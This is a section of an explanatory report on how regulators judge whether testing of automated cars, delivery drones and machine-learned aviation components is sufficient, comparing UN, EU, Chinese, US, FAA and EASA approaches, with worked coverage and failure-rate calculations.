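A rule that requires a manufacturer to state a metric and a target still leaves it wide discretion. In the earlier description of driving, which has ten attributes with four values each, four well-chosen tests can include every value of every attribute, so a manufacturer that counts single values could report 100% coverage. The same four tests contain at most 180 of the 720 pairs of values, or 25%, and at most 480 of the 7,680 triples, or 6%. A target of 95% could therefore be trivial or very demanding, depending on what the manufacturer counts, so the assessor has to judge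 the metric before interpreting the score.

The overall safety standard is also hard to measure. It requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the United States, objects that the draft did not define a baseline for such a driver or a way to show equivalence. It quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for standards of this kind "do not yet exist".

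### Adding up virtual, track and road tests

Combining the three kinds of test makes sense, since each can reach situations that the others cannot. If the fleet's operator lists ten driving tasks, such as turning across traffic, and pairs each with the four conditions, there are 40 combinations.

| Evidence | Boxes covered, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Road | 22 |
| Track | 8 |
| Simulation | 36 |
| Road or track | 25 |
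| All three combined | 38 |

The combined coverage is 95%, but 13 of the 38 covered boxes depend on simulation alone. If all 13 involve wet roads, and the engineers have checked the simulator only against dry ones, an assessor can rely on only 25 boxes, or 63% coverage.

The UN rules address part of this problem by requiring manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls these requirements extremely prescriptive because some extend to the qualifications of individual staff. It would rather have assessors examine whether a simulator's results are reliable. The objection to the staff requirements is fair, but assessors can only examine reliability if the manufacturer has compared the simulator's results with real runs in the conditions where it relies on the simulator.

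The rules also allow *confirmatory tests*, in which an assessor tries some scenarios independently. A European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would let assessors choose these tests based on the system's description and the claims in its safety case, and run them in simulation where the simulator is suitable.

Choosing scenarios at random would let an assessor put a limit on the share of claimed passes that would fail if repeated. Suppose a manufacturer claims 5,000 passes and an assessor repeats 60 of them, drawn at random. If all 60 pass again, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the claimed passes would fail. An assessor who picks the most suspicious scenarios is more likely to find a weakness but cannot calculate such a limit. Neither method tests whether the manufacturer chose the right scenarios.

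### The unfinished guidance

The working groups are writing a guidance and interpretation document to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules consistently. A revised draft went from the September 2026 session to the World Forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). R185 could therefore enter into force about two months before its guidance is final.

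The guidance may not supply the missing threshold even then. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would clarify that the guidance's examples are neither definitive nor compulsory, and that assessors should judge each safety case on its own merits.

Some of the drafts do narrow the choice of metric. To explain combined coverage, the European Commission proposed four things to measure, together with the ways they depend on each other:

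- the operating environment
- the system's driving abilities
- the types of scenario
- compliance with the rules of the road

According to a footnote to the proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), no single item can document coverage robustly. The fleet's original table deals only with the first item. If assessors adopted this reading, a manufacturer could no longer satisfy them by counting weather and light conditions alone.

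The drafts also cover moving to a new area. A manufacturer might not have to change its ODD if the new area is within the existing bounds and it has considered the conditions there, under bracketed text described by GlobalAutoRegs. It would have to amend the safety case if the traffic laws or behaviour differ from those the system has been shown to handle. WMG, a research and engineering group at the University of Warwick, proposed adding new traffic densities and new types of moving object to the relevant factors, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

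These tests mostly check whether something new appears, so they could fail to detect a change in how often familiar conditions occur. Such a change alone tripled the fleet's failure bound in the rainy city discussed earlier. An assessor should ask for the new operational profile even when the ODD stays the same.

### Reporting after approval

Under both sets of rules, the manufacturer's duties continue after approval. The manufacturer has to run an audited safety management system, monitor its vehicles in service and fit equipment that records safety data. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the draft GTR: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends.

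The definitions will affect the counts, as they did with California's disengagements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that a threshold based on "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. A threshold based on towing could include a car with a slightly damaged sensor, since an automated car may be unable to drive after a minor knock that a human driver would ignore. The Alliance prefers the thresholds that US companies already use for reporting to NHTSA.

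Consumer Reports is more concerned about what US reports leave out. It wants any American version of the rules to require the number of miles driven with the system on, because crash counts without them cannot show how safe a system is. It also wants each report to state whether:

- the car was outside its ODD
- a relevant part of the system had failed
- the car had asked a person to intervene or brought itself to a safe stop
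- a remote assistant or driver was involved

The last of these would have identified the remote assistant's wrong answer in the Austin school-bus case. The list still lacks conditions such as rain and darkness. An assessor could calculate an overall crash rate from these reports, but would also need the miles driven in each condition to weight that rate for a different service.

Serious crashes are too rare to give early warning, so regulators are also looking at *leading indicators*, which measure risky driving before anyone is hurt. The European Commission presented a study of two such indicators in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The study used SHRP2, a large collection of recordings of American drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Each indicator's score is the fraction of the time that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on that indicator than a randomly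 chosen piece of normal driving, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832.

An indicator that flags 90% of the stretches of driving that end in a crash and 1% of the others separates the two well, but crashes are so rare that most of its warnings would still be false. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, there will be about 1,100 false warnings for each correct one. An operator can still use the indicator to see whether risk is rising from month to month, but the operator first has to check that the link the study found between close following and crashes in human driving also holds for its own software.

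Software updates remain difficult to certify. At a UN meeting in late October, the Netherlands proposed that authorities examine how a manufacturer manages its data, development, testing and changes, so that they would not have to approve every updated model again. This suits software that developers retrain every month. But a good process can still produce a bad version, so it should at least include repeating the coverage tests on each version before release. Japan has separately asked the working group to consider systems in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, because their inner workings are hard to inspect after an accident.

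### Rules in the EU, China and the United States

The EU has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The original text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, lists a minimum set of traffic scenarios for assessment. Unlike the UN rules, it also includes a numerical criterion, in a note that suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative level for putting a system on the market. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport services.

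Assessing a system against a numerical rate still requires judgement. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, according to the zero-failure formula. The hypothetical fleet's million kilometres amount to about 33,000 hours at an average of 30 km/h, or roughly 0.1% of the requirement. A manufacturer cannot complete 30 million hours of driving before approval, so it has to argue from simulations, less serious events and the design of the system. An assessor has to decide whether the argument is convincing.

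China published its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers systems that need a person ready to take over (Level 3) and systems that do not (Level 4). If the person fails to respond, a Level 3 system must bring the vehicle to a safer state and be able to change lanes to do so. China's representative told a UN session in January that the national rules built on the draft GTR but had additional and more detailed provisions.

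American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates defects after sale. The vote for GTR 26 has not changed that. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing, and is due to take comments until 31 July 2027. For now, federal law does not require a company in the United States to show an assessor a coverage target before it puts driverless cars on the road.

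Two voluntary standards add some detail. ISO 34505 covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases, which is useful to a manufacturer that has to document its selection method. UL 4600, which Koopman helped write, lists topics that the safety case for an autonomous product has to address, but sets no required mileage. It also calls for independent assessment and for developers to track indicators that would show when an assumption in the safety case is no longer true.

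### Flight-hour tests for delivery drones

In September 2022 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a type certificate for the Matternet M2, a four-rotor drone that delivers packages weighing up to about 4 pounds. The FAA had written special criteria for it because many rules for crewed aircraft make little sense for a small uncrewed drone. The FAA relied heavily on a flight test of durability and reliability instead of examining every part in the usual detail.

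The drone has to complete the test without any failure that leads to:

- loss of flight
- loss of control
- loss of containment, meaning that the drone leaves the area where it is allowed to fly
- an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area

The flights must cover the full range of speeds, weights, distances, durations and routes, as well as wind, weather, temperature and air density. They must also cover the number of drones each pilot supervises, and night flying if the applicant wants permission for it. Unlike the minimum-hours rules for airline pilots, the criteria require the most adverse combinations of these conditions. The mix of routes and flight profiles must represent the planned operation.

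The test therefore combines exposure, coverage and representativeness in one requirement. Other clauses require the report to include all of a drone's flights once it has begun the test, so the applicant cannot leave out flights that went badly. The flights must not depend on exceptional piloting skill, and technicians may not do more maintenance than the manual prescribes.

The published criteria do not give a number of hours. The applicant and the FAA agree on one according to the risk, which depends partly on how many people live under the routes. The zero-failure formula shows what different totals would support:

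| Flight hours without a failure | 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 per 33 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 per 333 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours |

These are weak claims by the standards of passenger aviation, but a small drone that crashes usually does far less harm than an airliner. Claims about particular conditions are weaker still. If only 50 of 1,000 hours were at night, the night record alone would support an upper limit of only one failure per 17 hours. The required night flights show that the drone can fly at night, but give little idea of how often it would fail.

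The requirement for adverse combinations will make strong wind at maximum weight more common in the test than in service, even though the rules also require a representative mix. If those flights are harder for the drone, the extra ones make a clean record more convincing. The applicant should still record them separately, because the overall failure rate would otherwise describe a different mix of flights from the one customers will fly.

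An assessor also needs to know how many attempts came before the successful one. A drone whose true failure rate is at the 95% bound has a 5% chance of passing by luck. An applicant who started again after each failure without improving the design would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Fixing the cause of each failure justifies starting again, but the earlier attempts are still evidence of how well the team finds faults.

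The FAA proposed a different route in August 2025 for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, under new rules called Part 108. Manufacturers would test a drone against FAA-accepted standards and declare that it complied, instead of obtaining a type certificate. That would make approval faster for companies with many models, but much of the decision about how much testing is enough would move from individual negotiations with the FAA to the committees that write the standards.

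### Data requirements for machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 concept paper, defines two properties of the data behind a machine-learned component. A dataset is *complete* if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and *representative* if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs the component will receive in operation. The applicant defines "sufficiently" in its data requirements and must then show that the data meet them.

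EASA expects applicants to keep separate data for training, tuning and the final test. The training and test data may need different mixtures of conditions. Engineers might reasonably include extra wet nights in the training data so the software learns to handle them. If they do the same in the test data, they have to weight the results before stating a failure rate for the planned service.

The concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not fully autonomous aircraft. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The standards organisations EUROCAE and SAE have also been drafting a joint standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, for developing aviation products that use machine learning. Such a standard can set out the steps engineers should follow and what they should document, but each applicant will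 still have to find out how large a dataset its component needs.

### How the rules compare

| | Unit of exposure | Coverage duty | Numerical threshold | Who judges sufficiency | Duties after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN R185 and GTR 26 | None fixed | Reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries | None | Approval authority under R185; each country decides under GTR 26 | Monitoring and three levels of reporting |
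| EU 2022/1426 (original text) | Hours, for the indicative criterion | Minimum traffic scenarios, plus others relevant to the ODD | 1 death per 10 million hours, indicative | Approval authority | Monitoring and reporting |
| UL 4600 | None fixed | Topics that the safety case has to address | None | Independent assessor | Tracking of safety indicators |
| FAA criteria for the Matternet M2 | Flight hours | Listed conditions and their most adverse combinations | No failures; hours agreed case by case | FAA | Maintenance and reporting of certain failures |
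| EASA concept paper | Data samples | Complete and representative data | Set by the applicant | EASA | Continued safety assessment using operating data |

The drone criteria are the only ones in the table that require a failure-free series of operating hours. This test is practical for drones because a few of them can fly 1,000 hours within weeks, and the acceptable failure rate is high enough for 1,000 hours to be informative. For deaths caused by cars, the same method would need hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving.

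### Fixed thresholds or judgement

Carmakers and consumer advocates both complain that the UN rules lack objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that without guidance on how many scenarios are sufficient, manufacturers face "an infinite test space". US law also requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, so that companies can certify their own products. Consumer Reports wants criteria that NHTSA can use to check manufacturers when something goes wrong.

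A fixed threshold would help both. It would also prevent a manufacturer from choosing an easy metric after seeing its results, and make two assessors more likely to reach the same decision.

But manufacturers can find an easy way to meet any single number. If the rule were a million kilometres without a failure, the hypothetical fleet would already have passed, and another operator could pass by driving only on dry days. If the rule were 95% coverage, manufacturers would benefit from using broad categories. A number that suits a shuttle on a fixed route would also be far too lenient for a lorry crossing a continent. These are good reasons to let each manufacturer explain what its own system needs.

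Judgement works only if the person judging is competent and independent, and the two organisations disagree about how to ensure this. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and wants someone outside the company to assess them. The Alliance opposes a compulsory review before deployment. It argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the GTR, and that long reviews would delay safer cars. If the Alliance is right about capacity, that is also a reason to leave less to judgement, because an authority that cannot examine a safety case properly cannot tell whether a coverage target is reasonable or just convenient for the company. Strigini's observation that such analyses are often wrong, even in established industries, supports the same conclusion.

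Regulators could reduce the disagreement by prescribing how to calculate the required distance instead of setting a total. A rule might set the highest acceptable failure rate and the level of confidence, then require enough failure-free distance in each condition to support that rate in the planned service. With a limit of 3 failures per million km, the hypothetical fleet would meet the requirement only for dry days, and its operator would know to add the 400,000 km calculated earlier. The rule would automatically require less wet-night driving in a drier city. Assessors would still have to decide, before the operator submitted its record, how finely to divide the conditions and whether simulated distance counts.
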